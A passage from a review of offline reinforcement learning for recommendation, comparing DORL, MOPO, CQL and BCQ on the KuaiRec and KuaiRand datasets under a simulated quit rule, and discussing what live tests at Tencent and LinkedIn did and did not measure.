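Gao and colleagues tested DORL on two datasets from Kuaishou. In KuaiRec, 1,411 users had watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so the researchers could look up the response to almost any recommendation. The reward was the time watched divided by the video's length. KuaiRand contains about 1.2 million random recommendations inserted into ordinary feeds. The researchers used these to estimate the missing responses, with a click as the reward.

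Neither dataset shows when a user would have left if shown a different sequence of videos, so the researchers wrote a rule to decide this. In the main test, a simulated user left as soon as a category repeated within a window of four recommendations, or after 30 videos. The "dominant" categories are the most popular ones that together cover 80% of the training items. The first policy in the table below is trained on the same simulated users as MOPO and DORL but has no penalty.

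| Policy | KuaiRec: total reward | Videos | Dominant share | KuaiRand: total reward | Videos | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.0 | 15.6 | 36% | 10.9 | 25.3 | 31% |
| MOPO | 11.4 | 12.8 | 48% | 10.9 | 25.0 | 34% |
| DORL | 20.5 | 26.7 | 38% | 11.9 | 27.6 | 30% |
| CQL | 2.5 | 3.2 | 39% | 2.0 | 9.0 | 78% |
| BCQ | 2.1 | 3.0 | 67% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 100% |

On KuaiRec, MOPO's penalty raised the reward per video from 0.77 to 0.89 but also raised the share of dominant categories and shortened the sessions. When Gao and colleagues increased the penalty further, both the reward per video and the share of dominant categories rose, which supports their account of the mechanism. It is much less clear that the penalty lowered total reward. On KuaiRec, the difference between 11.4 with the penalty and 12.0 without it is well within the variation between training stages, and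 on KuaiRand the two totals were the same.

DORL's sessions on KuaiRec were 11 videos longer than those of the policy without a penalty, which is a large gain. DORL recommended dominant categories slightly more often than that policy, so avoiding popular categories doesn't explain the gain. Another method, which reweights the training data, cut the share of dominant categories to 22%, but its sessions lasted only 16.7 videos. Under the quit rule, session length depended on how the categories were spaced. In a test with a window of only one recommendation, other model-based methods beat DORL.

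CQL and BCQ did worst, but they were at a disadvantage because they had to learn from the logs alone, which the quit rule had cut into sessions. The other three methods could train on simulated users. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the gap in performance to this difference in training.

They also looked for harmful effects of repetition in real behaviour, using more than 300 million video interactions and a billion plays from a music service. Among people with similar activity, those whose viewing or listening was more repetitive were less likely to return the next day. This makes the quit rule more plausible, but it doesn't establish that repetition drove people away, because somebody who is losing interest in an app may also explore less.

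Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *ROLeR*, argue that neither caution nor variety helps much if the predicted rewards are wrong. They correct the predictions using the responses of similar users, and measure uncertainty by how different those users are from the person receiving recommendations. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *DARLR*, keep DORL's entropy term but update both the predicted rewards and the uncertainty penalty during training, using reference users who are similar to the person but not all similar to each other. Both papers report better results than earlier methods on four public datasets. However, a penalty based on distance from similar users would be largest for people with unusual tastes, who may have the most to lose from a feed of popular items.

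### What the live tests counted

Tencent's 2022 test measured time spent and interactions, its first 2024 test measured time spent and the number of videos watched for over ten seconds, and LinkedIn's tests measured visits, notifications and clicks. Only Yuan and colleagues reported a direct sign of annoyance, the number of unfollows. None of these tests reported how varied the recommendations were, so they can't confirm or rule out the loss of variety that Gao and colleagues saw in simulation.

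Most of the tests were also too short to detect a gradual loss of variety. If a cautious policy narrows what people see, the next policy learns from narrower logs, and the effect may take many rounds of training to appear. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested their policy within a one-week window and could not measure engagement over, say, a year.

The tests did not measure exposure to harmful content either. A pessimistic policy could increase that exposure even if its estimates were correct. As with the misleading but popular health article, a penalty for uncertainty barely lowers the value of gambling videos that someone watches for hours. Preventing this requires a rule about the content or a reward that accounts for the harm. The clearest increase in unwanted contact in these tests came from LinkedIn's network without CQL, which sent 7.72% more notifications,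 and people were less likely to open them.
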